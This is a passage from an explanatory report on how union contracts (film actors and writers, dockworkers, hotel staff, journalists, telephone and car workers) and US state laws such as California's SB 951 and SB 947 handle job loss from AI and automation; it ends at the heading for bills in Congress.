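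A studio can also use a replica it did not make, such as one the actor already owned. The 2023 contract required consent and contributions to the union's benefit funds for this use, but left the fee open to negotiation. The 2026 contract, which runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, sets a minimum fee. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which reproduces parts of the union's own summary, gives this minimum as the day performer rate. The actor also receives residuals, the payments for later showings, if a live performance would have earned them.

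Several other changes deal with ways in which a studio could have avoided the 2023 rules:

- A studio can now make a replica from ordinary footage of an actor, without a scan. Such a replica has the same protections as one that involved a scan.
- A studio can digitally alter a performance without further consent if it stays within what was "scripted". This now means a script that the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene, so the studio cannot rewrite the scene later and alter the performance to match.
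- A studio will need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language, but only in productions that start filming from July 2027.
- During a strike, a studio may not use a replica if that use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The strike rule protects the union's bargaining power as well as individual actors. Without it, a studio with replicas of its whole cast could finish a series during a strike, which would leave the actors with much less to bargain with in 2030.

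The right to refuse a scan most helps actors whom the studio cannot easily replace. Stars can refuse and keep the part, while an unknown actor may lose it. Studios must now have a business reason for asking to scan someone, but they do not have to volunteer it. Lesser-known actors probably benefit more from the minimum fees than from the right to refuse.

An actor's replica can eliminate other people's work even when the actor is well paid for it. If the replica performs a scene, the studio may not need a make-up artist, a driver or a camera crew that day, and the actor's consent and fee do not help those workers.

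### Synthetic performers

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that fills a performer's role but is not a replica of a particular real person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, whose appearance in 2025 made the subject a major dispute in Hollywood. The 2023 contract already required studios to notify the union and bargain before using one. The 2026 contract adds that studios do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production.

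The studio has to show that the synthetic performer adds significant value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, says in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* that replicas and synthetic performers have very similar capabilities, so the test greatly narrows the use of synthetic performers. If he is right, the main advantage of a synthetic performer is that the studio doesn't need an actor's consent or have to pay an actor, and it isn't obvious that a lower wage bill counts as value to the production.

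The union and the studios did not define "significant additional value". A studio could argue that the money it saves on minor characters pays for better effects, which make a better film. An arbitrator might have to decide whether that counts, and the first few rulings could matter more than the wording of the contract.

If a studio breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned in the role. If damages were capped at the actor's wage, a studio would risk little by ignoring the rule, because at worst it would pay what it had tried to save. The contract does not guarantee, however, that an arbitrator will award more.

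The contract's definition of a synthetic performer also leaves gaps. It covers only characters that give the clear impression of being a real person and are not voiced by a human. It therefore seems to exclude a character with a generated face and body but a human voice actor, even though that character would replace an on-screen actor.

Members approved the contract with 91.42% of the vote, but only 19.25% returned a ballot, so about 18% of those eligible voted in favour. According to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, the union cannot call a strike over AI performers until 2030, and some members warned that studios would face little constraint on using them. If synthetic performers improve much faster than expected, the union will have to rely on bargaining and arbitration for the next three and a half years.

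### Commercials

Actors in advertisements have a separate SAG-AFTRA contract. *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025) explains that the contract provides rules for using replicas to generate new performances without the actor present. The two sides reached the agreement without a strike.

An advertiser must normally give the actor 48 hours' notice before starting work to create or use a replica, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It can also get consent in advance for commercials it has not yet hired the actor to make, if it describes the performances in reasonably specific terms. According to the union SAG-AFTRA's announcement, *Board Approves Commercials Contracts* (2025), the contract also restricts, for the first time, the use of performers' work to train generative AI.

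Replicas may reduce paid work sooner in advertising than in film. An advertiser often wants many versions of the same short performance, for different products, regions or seasons. It might once have called the actor back for each version, but it can now use a replica to make them all after one recording session. Advance consent is convenient for the advertiser, but the actor has to judge the offer before knowing how many sessions the replica will replace.

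### What studios can still do with AI

Article 72 of the writers' contract requires a studio to disclose its use of AI only when it gives a writer AI-generated text to work from. An executive could ask a program for 50 film plots, pick one and describe it to a writer in a meeting without having to disclose anything. The writer would still get the proper fee for the script, but another writer might have sold the studio an original idea if the program had not supplied one.

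The guild and the studios may also disagree about text written only partly by AI. On its guidance page, the guild tells members that studios must disclose material that incorporates AI text. But the contract requires disclosure of material "produced by" generative AI, and a studio could read that wording as excluding an outline that an executive wrote with some help from AI.

Published AI text is another exception. If a company publishes an AI-written novel and a studio adapts it, the screenwriter may get only the fee and credit for an adaptation. Studios have promised not to evade the rules by publishing AI text, but the guild would have to prove that a studio published the text for that purpose. The promise does not seem to cover a novel from an unrelated publisher.

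Article 72 does not count AI text as literary material, but it does not expressly forbid a studio to film it, so a studio could even leave out the writer. A studio could also use AI to revise a writer's finished script instead of paying another writer at least $23,077 for a polish. In 2023 the guild demanded that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", McGuireWoods reports, but it did not win that wording. The guild would probably object that these uses violate the spirit of the contract, but the wording would have given it a stronger case.

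The contract also binds only the companies that have signed it. These include the major studios and hundreds of smaller production companies, but a new company that makes films with AI does not have to sign. Guild members may not write for companies that have not signed, which makes it hard for those companies to hire established writers. A company that needs hardly any writers is therefore under less pressure to sign.

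A studio that has signed SAG-AFTRA's contract can still make some programmes on weaker terms, such as vertical dramas, which are short serials for phones. The studio can negotiate actors' pay for them freely, and many of the contract's usual conditions do not apply. If a major studio starts making them on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask for talks but cannot insist on a result.

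Enforcement depends heavily on what the unions can find out. The WGA asks members to report any AI material a studio gives them and any request to use AI. It also tells them to refuse AI transcription of their pitches, because a transcript gives the studio free written material. If the guild suspects a violation, it can request relevant information under federal labour law and take the case to arbitration. But a writer may not recognise AI text in a well-edited draft, and a writer who does may hesitate to accuse a studio that could offer more work.

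### Writers' employment since 2023

The guild counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the previous season. In its 2026 summary, it again blames the industry's contraction for job losses. The decline does not show that the AI clauses failed, because several other things happened at the same time.

The strikes stopped most American production for months in 2023. Streaming services were also ordering fewer series, after years of spending heavily to attract subscribers. The minimum staffing rules covered only seasons whose first episode was written after 1 December 2023, so they affected little of the 2023–24 season.

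The staffing rules also could not have prevented a fall in the number of series. A studio that makes ten series of ten episodes each must generally hire at least 50 writers. If it cuts back to six series, it needs only 30, so it can eliminate 20 jobs without breaking the contract or using AI.

It is just as hard to show that the clauses worked. The major studios all accepted them at the same time, so there is no similar group without them for comparison. If few studios have given writers AI screenplays, that may be because Article 72 removed the savings from doing so, because the screenplays were poor, or because studios worried about copyright.

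More detailed records could give a better answer because they could show two patterns that total employment cannot. If studios were using AI to replace early drafts, the guild might see fewer first-draft fees per film. If the staffing rules were saving jobs, many writers' rooms would have exactly the minimum number of writers, and few would be just below it in seasons the rules do not cover.

The 90% vote for the 2026 agreement is also weak evidence about the AI clauses. Members voted on the whole contract, which included a projected $280 million in new studio money for their health plan. In her statement on the result, Michele Mulroney, president of the guild's western branch, mentioned the contraction of the industry and the cost of healthcare, but not AI.

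## What do other union contracts say about automation?

American unions outside film and television have mostly won notice, talks and severance when employers automate, but employers still make the final decision. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have won more, including a ban on some machines and minimum staffing for others. At Hyundai in South Korea, the union demanded a veto over humanoid robots but settled for a promise of information.

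### When a US employer must bargain

The National Labor Relations Act requires a unionised employer to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but it does not require the two sides to agree. If talks deadlock, the employer can usually put its last offer into effect. Two Supreme Court rulings, neither of them about software, largely determine whether an employer must bargain at all before replacing people with software.

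In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant for less. The Court held that the company should have bargained over the decision itself. The company had not changed its basic operation or invested any capital, and talks with the union might have reduced its labour costs. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its scope. He thought employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

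The Court followed much of Stewart's reasoning in *First National Maintenance* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over fees and dismissed the employees who worked there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons, but did have to bargain over the effects on workers, such as severance and transfers, early enough for the talks to matter. In a footnote, the justices expressly left open how the law treats automation.

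An AI agent does not fit neatly into either case. Suppose the customer-service company with 200 employees is American and has a union. The union could argue that renting an agent by the month resembles *Fibreboard*, because a cheaper supplier takes over the same work and the company invests almost nothing. The company would answer that the agent is labour-saving machinery. The company probably has the better argument, although Stewart is very unlikely to have been thinking of a machine that an employer rents and can cancel with a month's notice.

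A union therefore can't count on bargaining over more than the effects of automation unless its contract gives it that right. The legal penalty for skipping those talks is also small. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, normally orders limited back pay, with a minimum of two weeks' wages.

### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and port employers. Their contract covers 24,000 employees at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The union went on strike for three days in 2024 before reaching the deal, which nearly 99% of voting members approved (Fortune, 2025). The contract runs until 30 September 2030.

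USMX's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment until then. It defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". On its own, this would be a weak limit, because an employer could comply by having one person watch ten machines. The contract makes that harder by banning remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships and by setting minimum staffing levels for the cranes that stack containers in the yard. An operator may run a new yard crane remotely but must control its movements, and each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

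Like the minimum staffing rule for television writers, the yard-crane rule also protects people whom the employer has not yet hired.

For other new technology, the employer must notify the union before it buys any equipment, software or hardware. It must describe the effects on safety and productivity, the number of people who will operate the technology and any new work it will create. The local union and the employer then have 120 days to agree. If they don't, a joint committee gets 30 days, and then an arbitrator settles any remaining issues. The process can take about seven months, plus the hearing. The union can delay a system and influence its staffing, but the arbitrator's decision binds both sides. The employer can skip these steps for minor technology that does not reduce staffing or hours if both sides' committee chairs agree.

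The ban on buying first matters because an employer that has already paid for a system has a strong reason to use it. But the contract allows a trial of up to about 30 days during the talks, so the union can see what the system does before agreeing to staffing levels.

If the union suspects a breach, it can demand an audit by an outside firm that both sides choose. An employer that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for dockworkers. At the current top rate of $54 an hour, that equals the basic pay for about 23 eight-hour shifts. A large terminal might save more than that by breaking the rules, but if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold its members' labour, leaving the terminal unable to handle cargo. The contract does not require anyone to publish the audits or the arbitrators' awards on new technology, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often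 the union has used these powers.

### What followed the 1960 agreements

In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union (now the International Longshore and Warehouse Union) gave up many of its work rules and let employers introduce machines. The union's rules had limited the weight of each load, set the size of work gangs and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo twice. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. Fully registered dockworkers received a guarantee against layoffs, a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their work, and up to $7,920 on retirement.

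The bargain went well for both sides at first. Trade grew, partly because of military cargo for the Vietnam War, and the union never had to use the income guarantee during the first agreement. It shared the unused money among eligible members in 1966. Employers probably saved far more than they had paid in. It is hard to credit the guarantees with saving jobs, because the growth in trade meant the ports needed many of these workers anyway.

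Shipping containers then reduced the work much further. Disputes over who would pack and unpack them helped cause a strike in 1971, the longest in the history of the West Coast docks. Afterwards the union won a new income guarantee. Over the following decades, the ports handled far more cargo with fewer dockworkers, mainly because employers did not replace everyone who retired. The 1960 agreement had protected workers already employed when the machines arrived, but its full guarantees did not cover casual or partly registered workers.

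In its 2023 contract talks, the union secured a set number of mechanics at automated terminals, but S&P Global reports that it had less success offsetting the automation it had accepted earlier.

On the East Coast, the ILA got a share of the savings. An arbitration panel ruled in November 1960 that employers must pay a royalty on container cargo that union members had not packed or unpacked. USMX's contract still includes a royalty of $1 a ton from that year and another from 1977, both of which supplement dockworkers' wages. A third, from 1971, helps fund their healthcare. These royalties rise with the amount of cargo, whereas the West Coast employers had paid a fixed sum. They pay dockworkers when containers replace their labour, but do not require employers to keep a particular number of dockworkers.

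### Las Vegas hotels

The Culinary Union represents about 60,000 hospitality workers in Las Vegas and Reno, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*. Its 2018 contracts with casino companies such as Caesars and MGM provided for notice, negotiations, free training and payments to workers laid off because of new technology, according to the newspaper's *Pandemic accelerates adoption of self-service tech in resorts*.

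The union strengthened these terms in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reports that Caesars must give six months' notice of AI, robots or other new technology, and offer affected workers retraining, severance and continued benefits. If technology eliminates a job, the employee receives $2,000 for each year of service, according to Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*.

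Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer, says the protections also apply if a system has no effect at first but eliminates jobs later. Hotels may receive new versions of AI products without buying anything new. For example, a hotel might install an assistant that answers questions about the pool, and an update two years later might enable it to take over the reservations desk. A clause limited to the original installation would not cover the resulting job losses.

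The severance formula gives newer staff much less protection. Someone with 20 years' service receives $40,000 and someone with two years receives $4,000, although the hotel saves about the same amount by automating either job. The hotel therefore has a financial reason to start with departments with newer staff, if it can choose.

Pappageorge told the newspaper that the union has invoked the technology protections "multiple times every month" since 2023. That is good evidence that the union uses the protections, but not that they have saved jobs, because a claim might end in training, severance or an abandoned plan.

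Other hotel workers have similar terms. One Marriott contract requires 165 days' notice of new technology and 30 days' notice before a hotel changes or expands technology it already has, according to The Meeting Magazines. Displaced workers have priority for other openings at the hotel, which could keep a housekeeper employed if another job is available.

### How journalists enforced their contract with Politico

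The union contract for journalists at the news company Politico lets the company adopt AI under certain conditions. Politico must give 60 days' notice of technology that will "materially and substantively impact" the journalists' duties or that may lead to layoffs (Washington-Baltimore News Guild, 2024). The union can bargain over the effects during those 60 days. If the union and Politico do not agree, Politico may proceed with its final proposal.

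The contract also barred AI layoffs for its first 15 months, until the end of April 2025. Since then, it has allowed them but required Politico to try to make AI-related cuts by leaving posts empty instead. If Politico does lay off a journalist because of AI, it must offer retraining where practicable and add ten weeks' pay to the normal severance. A journalist with ten years' service would get 30 weeks' pay instead of 20, health insurance for the same period, and priority for suitable vacancies for nine months.

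Two AI products led to a dispute over the contract in 2024. One published live summaries of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator found that Politico had introduced both without the notice, bargaining or human oversight the contract required. Nobody edited the summaries before publication, and the reports contained "glaring errors".

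The guild filed its first grievances in August 2024 and won the ruling on 26 November 2025. NewsGuild's *VICTORY* reports that the two sides then negotiated for months before Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries. This shows that a union can use an AI clause to get a product taken out of use, but enforcement was slow, and the convention was long over by the time the guild won.

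The case also had little to do with layoffs. The guild won because Politico had skipped the procedure and published text without human oversight. If Politico gave proper notice and had editors check every report, it could introduce a similar tool over the guild's objections. The oversight rule would still preserve some editing work, but the contract does not set a minimum number of editors.

ABC News journalists have stronger job protection. Their contract bars the company from laying off current employees because of generative AI, according to CJR. The company must also give notice of new AI systems, negotiate over their impact and meet with the union twice a year. This protection has the same gaps as other limits on dismissal, since ABC could still leave jobs empty when people resign or attribute a layoff to cost-cutting.

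### Call centres and telephone companies

In 1980 the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and AT&T, which then ran most of the US telephone network, agreed to set up joint committees on technological change. AT&T had to give the union at least six months' notice of major changes that could affect its members, then discuss options such as retraining and transfers. The committees could make recommendations, but AT&T made the final decisions.

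Later contracts at AT&T and other telephone companies kept versions of this clause, while the companies continued to replace operators. With six months' notice, a union has time to find other jobs for its members, but the committee cannot require the company to keep the old ones. The word "major" is also a problem with AI, because an agent could take over a call centre's work through a series of small updates.

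The Communications Workers of America (CWA) has also turned to legislation. In *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California*, it welcomes a 2026 state law that requires large businesses to give customers timely access to a human agent during business hours. Unlike a contract, the law also covers companies without a union. It could preserve some call-centre work, but if most customers are content with the AI, a company could probably comply with far fewer agents than it has now.

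### Hyundai's humanoid robots

Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. According to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026), the group announced plans in January 2026 to build 30,000 humanoid robots a year by 2028. The robots are due to start work at its car plant in Georgia that year and later at its other factories.

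The South Korean union demanded a veto over the robots, and 92% of those voting authorised a strike (Stan, *Hyundai robot strike*, 2026). Korean workers could also keep their jobs but lose pay. *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (Financial News, 2026) describes talks about replacing hourly wages with monthly salaries in case robots reduce overtime.

There is disagreement over how far the strikes were about robots. In *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, Lee (2026) expected the union to use the threat of a strike to secure job protections. Hyundai replied in July that the union's demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that the first robots would go to the US plant (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). By August the main disputes were over pay, bonuses, the retirement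 age and the return of dismissed workers.

Hyundai Motor's union struck for 60 hours in total. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry estimates of 55,200 vehicles in lost production and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales. In the settlement, both sides accepted that AI and robotics were essential to the company's future. Hyundai agreed to share information on new projects, and the two sides agreed to respond jointly to changes in the industry. The published terms give the union no veto and set no penalty if Hyundai shares information late.

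Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) interprets the deal as a trade between the speed of automation and job security. The promise benefits future workers, whom American contracts often leave out, but 500 hires are equal to only 1.3% of the union's 39,638 members. Hyundai could keep the promise and still employ fewer people in 2028 if more than 500 leave.

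Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the vote (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*). The outcome does not rule out a strike winning a veto over robots, because the union had several other demands to trade and Hyundai had not yet scheduled Atlas for its Korean plants.

### Proposals to strengthen bargaining

Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reports that American unions now treat limits on AI layoffs as a priority in contract talks. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, wants Congress to make those talks easier for unions to win. Its *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs but need unions to secure protections. The Politico case supports part of this argument, since journalists themselves challenged the error-filled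 reports.

The institute supports the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions and would fine employers that violate workers' rights to organise. If a new union and an employer could not agree on a first contract, arbitrators could set its terms. The bill would also stop employers from permanently replacing strikers. These changes would give unions more bargaining power but would not require employers to bargain over automation decisions, so each union would still have to win its own AI clause.

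Business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce oppose the bill, arguing that arbitrators could impose terms an employer never accepted and that the bill would override state laws that let workers refuse to pay union fees. On automation, employers can also cite *First National Maintenance*, in which the Supreme Court recognised that managers may need speed, flexibility and secrecy. A company that has to negotiate for seven months could lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

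That concern is more serious for a call centre than for a port. A client can move its calls to a non-union supplier fairly quickly, while a shipping line has few other places to unload on the East Coast. Bargaining across a whole industry would reduce the problem because competitors would face the same delay, but American unions usually bargain with one employer at a time.

### What makes a clause enforceable

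| Contract | What triggers it | What the employer must do | Remedy or compensation | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East and Gulf Coast docks | Plan to buy new technology | Negotiate, then accept arbitration; obey bans and staffing minimums | $10,000 a day; possible withdrawal of labour | Results not generally public |
| Las Vegas hotels | New technology that could affect jobs | Six months' notice; training | $2,000 per year of service and continued benefits | Several times a month, according to the union |
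| Politico | AI that substantially changes duties or may cause layoffs | 60 days' notice and talks; human oversight of AI in newsgathering | Arbitration; ten extra weeks' severance | Two AI products withdrawn |
| AT&T, 1980 | Major technological change | Six months' notice and discussion | No power to stop the change | Companies continued to automate |
| Hyundai, 2026 | New projects and technology | Share information; hire 500 people | No published penalty | Too early to tell |

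A clause is easier to enforce if both sides can tell when it applies. A dock employer knows whether it is about to buy software, but Politico has to judge whether a tool will "materially and substantively" change journalists' duties, and it has an incentive to decide that it won't. The best trigger for AI would probably combine the two, requiring notice before every purchase and again when an update takes over more work.

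Notice must also come before the employer commits to the technology. Six months' notice has limited use if the company has already signed a five-year contract for an AI agent and promised investors the savings. The dockworkers' ban on buying first directly addresses this problem.

The size of the remedy matters most when automation would save a lot of money. Suppose an employer replaces 30 workers who each earn $50,000 and have five years' service, saving $1.5 million a year in wages before paying for the AI. Severance under the Las Vegas formula would cost $300,000, or about ten weeks of savings. Politico's terms would cost about $577,000, or 20 weeks of savings. Those payments help the workers, but an employer that expected to use the AI for years would still go ahead. The minimum legal remedy for skipping effects bargaining, two weeks' back pay, would cost only about $58,000.

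The docks' penalty of $10,000 a day would total $3.65 million over a year, well above the savings in this example. A quick order to switch off the AI could also remove the incentive to break the contract. The dispute over Politico's tools lasted more than a year, so a union also needs a fast way to stop a system while an arbitrator hears the case.

Even well-written clauses have to be renewed. The Politico contract, for example, expires on 31 January 2027, and the guild's right to take new disputes to arbitration ends then unless the two sides agree to an extension.

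## What do US bills and state laws require of employers?

US employers that replace workers with AI must usually give 60 days' notice of a large layoff, but they have few other duties. New York and Connecticut also require them to disclose whether AI contributed to the layoff, and California will soon require more detail. California has also reserved some university and public school jobs for people. Congress has not passed any of the main bills on AI and job loss, and all of them will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

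### The federal WARN Act

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 applies to employers with at least 100 employees, not counting most part-timers and recent hires. These employers must notify the workers or their union, the state and the local government in writing at least 60 days before a plant closing or mass layoff.

A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a distinct unit within it, in which at least 50 people lose their jobs within 30 days. A layoff without a shutdown counts only if at least 500 people lose their jobs, or if at least 50 do and they make up at least a third of the site's workforce.

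The customer-service company with 200 employees could therefore replace its whole team of 40 without giving federal notice. If the team had 60 people and the company closed it, the company would probably owe notice for shutting down a unit. If it kept ten of them to check the AI agent's replies, it would probably owe nothing, because the 50 it laid off would be only a quarter of the workforce.

Employers can't easily avoid the Act by splitting one layoff into several, because layoffs within 90 days count together unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. But a company that automates over a year or two may never reach the threshold.

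No government agency enforces the right to notice, so workers have to sue. A court can award them up to 60 days' pay and benefits. An employer that doesn't want to wait can pay workers for the 60 days instead, which costs about $8,200 in wages for someone earning $50,000 a year. The Act allows shorter notice for unforeseen events, but a company that has tested an AI agent for months would struggle to claim that exception.

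The federal notice does not have to give a reason for the layoff. Some states have added their own requirements. New Jersey, for example, requires 90 days' notice of a mass layoff and a week's severance for each full year of service. These requirements cost employers more than any of the AI-specific state laws do, and they apply whatever the cause of the layoff, so an employer can't avoid them by denying that AI was involved.

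### New York and Connecticut

New York's own WARN Act covers employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state and requires 90 days' notice. It applies to closings in which at least 25 people lose their jobs. It also applies to layoffs of at least 250 people, or of at least 25 if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. If the customer-service company were in New York and replaced all 40 people on the team, it would probably have to give notice of a closing, but it still wouldn't have to give notice if it dismissed only 30.

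New York added its AI question in 2025, and no employer's notice cited AI in the following year. The state has roughly 6% of American jobs, so its proportional share of the job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the Challenger count would be about 3,300 for January to November 2025 and 8,500 for the same months of 2026. Some of those cuts would have been too small or too gradual to require a notice, and others were only planned, but this probably doesn't fully explain why no notice cited AI.

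Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, also requires employers that file a WARN notice to disclose whether the job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, Giella reports. Connecticut has no general layoff-notice law, so the requirement applies only to layoffs large enough to need notice under the federal WARN Act. The law's other employment provisions concern algorithmic management. For example, employers must tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions.

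### California's SB 951

California's version of the WARN Act (Cal-WARN) covers sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year. It requires 60 days' notice of a closing, a move of at least 100 miles, or a layoff of 50 or more employees within 30 days. Unlike the federal Act, it has no test of whether a layoff affects at least a third of the site's employees. It doesn't apply to job losses at the end of a film or construction project if the employees were hired only for that project.

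SB 951 changes what goes into the notice. According to the law firm Littler, in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the coverage thresholds, notice period and penalties stay the same. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces, applies when AI or other automated technology causes the layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating positions. The employer must then state:

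- how many layoffs are substantially due to the technology, in which occupations and at which locations
- which of the workers' job functions the technology will take over
- what type of AI system or other technology it is

The notice must have "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. The state's Employment Development Department must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide summary every quarter.

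This is much more useful than New York's question. If 20 insurers report that AI now handles first-stage claims, a clerk who loses that job knows to look for a different kind of work. The phrase "will be automated" also helps the state, because it suggests that employers must report automation they have planned but not finished.

The enacted text of SB 951 doesn't set a start date, so under California's usual rule the law should take effect on 1 January 2027. Giella gives July 2027, but that is the start date of SB 947, which the governor signed on the same day as SB 951.

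The original bill went much further. The successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show what Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, its author, gave up:

| | Original bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days |
| Trigger | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 workers, as in Cal-WARN |
| Other jobs with the employer | Displaced workers bid first if the employer has more than 100 workers | No right |
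| Dismissal during the notice period | Only for a substantiated cause | No special limit |
| Permanent end to hiring because of AI | Employer must notify the state | State studies the subject |

If the customer-service company dismissed 30 people, the original bill would have given them 90 days' notice and a right to bid first for other jobs. Under the final law, they would get nothing because 30 is below the threshold.

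One change helped workers by widening the range of layoffs covered. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), the June version covered only layoffs that technology caused "in whole". Almost any employer can point to a second cause, such as a fall in sales, so employers would have had to give very few notices under that wording.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) estimated that the April version would cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year after that.

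Enforcement is a weak point. Under Cal-WARN, an employer that fails to give notice owes workers back pay and faces a penalty of up to $500 a day. It is unclear whether this applies to an employer that gives 60 days' notice but doesn't mention AI. If it doesn't, the employer may owe nothing for the omission.

The study of hiring could be more important than the notices. The Employment Development Department must report to the legislature by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. The law defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as a permanent end to hiring for a job because of AI, even if the people already in that job stay. Many companies would prefer to shrink a team this way, and layoff notices don't cover it. But the department only has to include one of four listed items, and one of those is a summary of existing research, so it could comply without collecting new data or proposing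 a notice for hiring freezes.

More changes to Cal-WARN may follow. In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state's labour agency to recommend updates that would give earlier warning of changes in the economy, according to the law firm Reed Smith. His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide what to do with the recommendations.

### When software recommends a dismissal

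California's SB 947 requires a person to corroborate dismissals and disciplinary decisions based primarily on software. If that person can't corroborate the software's output, or finds it wrong or misleading, the employer may not use it. The law applies from 1 July 2027.

The employer must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. In the notice, the employer must explain that it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the result, and must provide a contact for questions. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

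These duties apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on the system, so an employer could claim that the score was one factor among several. The law partly guards against this. Once someone has shown in a legal case that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

Suppose the customer-service company lets a scoring program choose which 30 people to dismiss. SB 947 appears to cover this, since each choice is a termination decision. A manager would have to check all 30 choices.

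The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so the company would owe $15,000 for all 30 unchecked dismissals if each counted as one violation. The bill as introduced let workers sue for damages, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, who can seek much larger sums, including punitive damages. A separate California law, which lets workers sue for some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, may also apply. A union can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement if the agreement provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

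### Jobs that California reserves for people

Several other California laws from September 2026 reserve certain jobs for people. SB 928 prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), and AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people. In 2024, the state had already required community college courses to have a qualified person as the instructor.

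These are the strongest protections in any of the new US laws because they reserve work for people, but they don't set the number of jobs. A university could put 200 students in a class instead of 50, have AI mark the essays, and hire one lecturer where it used to hire four, and every course would still have a human teacher. A court might have to decide whether the university had "replaced" the other three. This would be hardest to decide for lecturers on short contracts, because the university can just not rehire them.

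The school law requires employees to be people, but it may not stop a district from buying software that does a clerk's work, because software isn't an employee in any ordinary legal sense. The law's effect depends on whether the software counts as a purchased tool or as filling the clerk's post.

AB 1979, which is narrower, makes licensed health professionals the decision-makers in clinical practice, but it doesn't stop a hospital from using AI to have fewer of them make more decisions. AB 1609, the law on access to human customer service, requires large businesses to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of their asking for one.

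In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) also counts a new tax credit for local newsrooms as an AI labour law, because a publisher that replaces reporters with AI loses the credit.

### What Newsom vetoed

Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed hardest for in 2026, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Union leaders had told Newsom that the bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Both bills he vetoed concerned health care, and one would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals.

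Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members, Merchant reports. That is shorter than the six months' notice in the Las Vegas hotel contracts, but it would have come before the purchase, whereas an SB 951 notice comes after the employer has decided on the layoff.

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, an earlier version of SB 947 that also covered hiring and promotion. He objected that it "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to the trade publication HR Dive. He also thought the bill restricted employers too broadly and failed to address actual misuse. In his veto letter, he pointed out that it overlapped with new rules from the state's privacy agency, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

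SB 947 addresses most of these objections. It no longer covers hiring or promotion, and employers have to notify only people they disciplined or dismissed mainly because of a system's output. Using AI to plan shifts doesn't require a notice under this law. The bill still overlaps with the privacy agency's rules, which covered businesses must continue to follow. Newsom signed it anyway, so the overlap was probably not his main concern, or the politics had changed.

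### Bills in Congress

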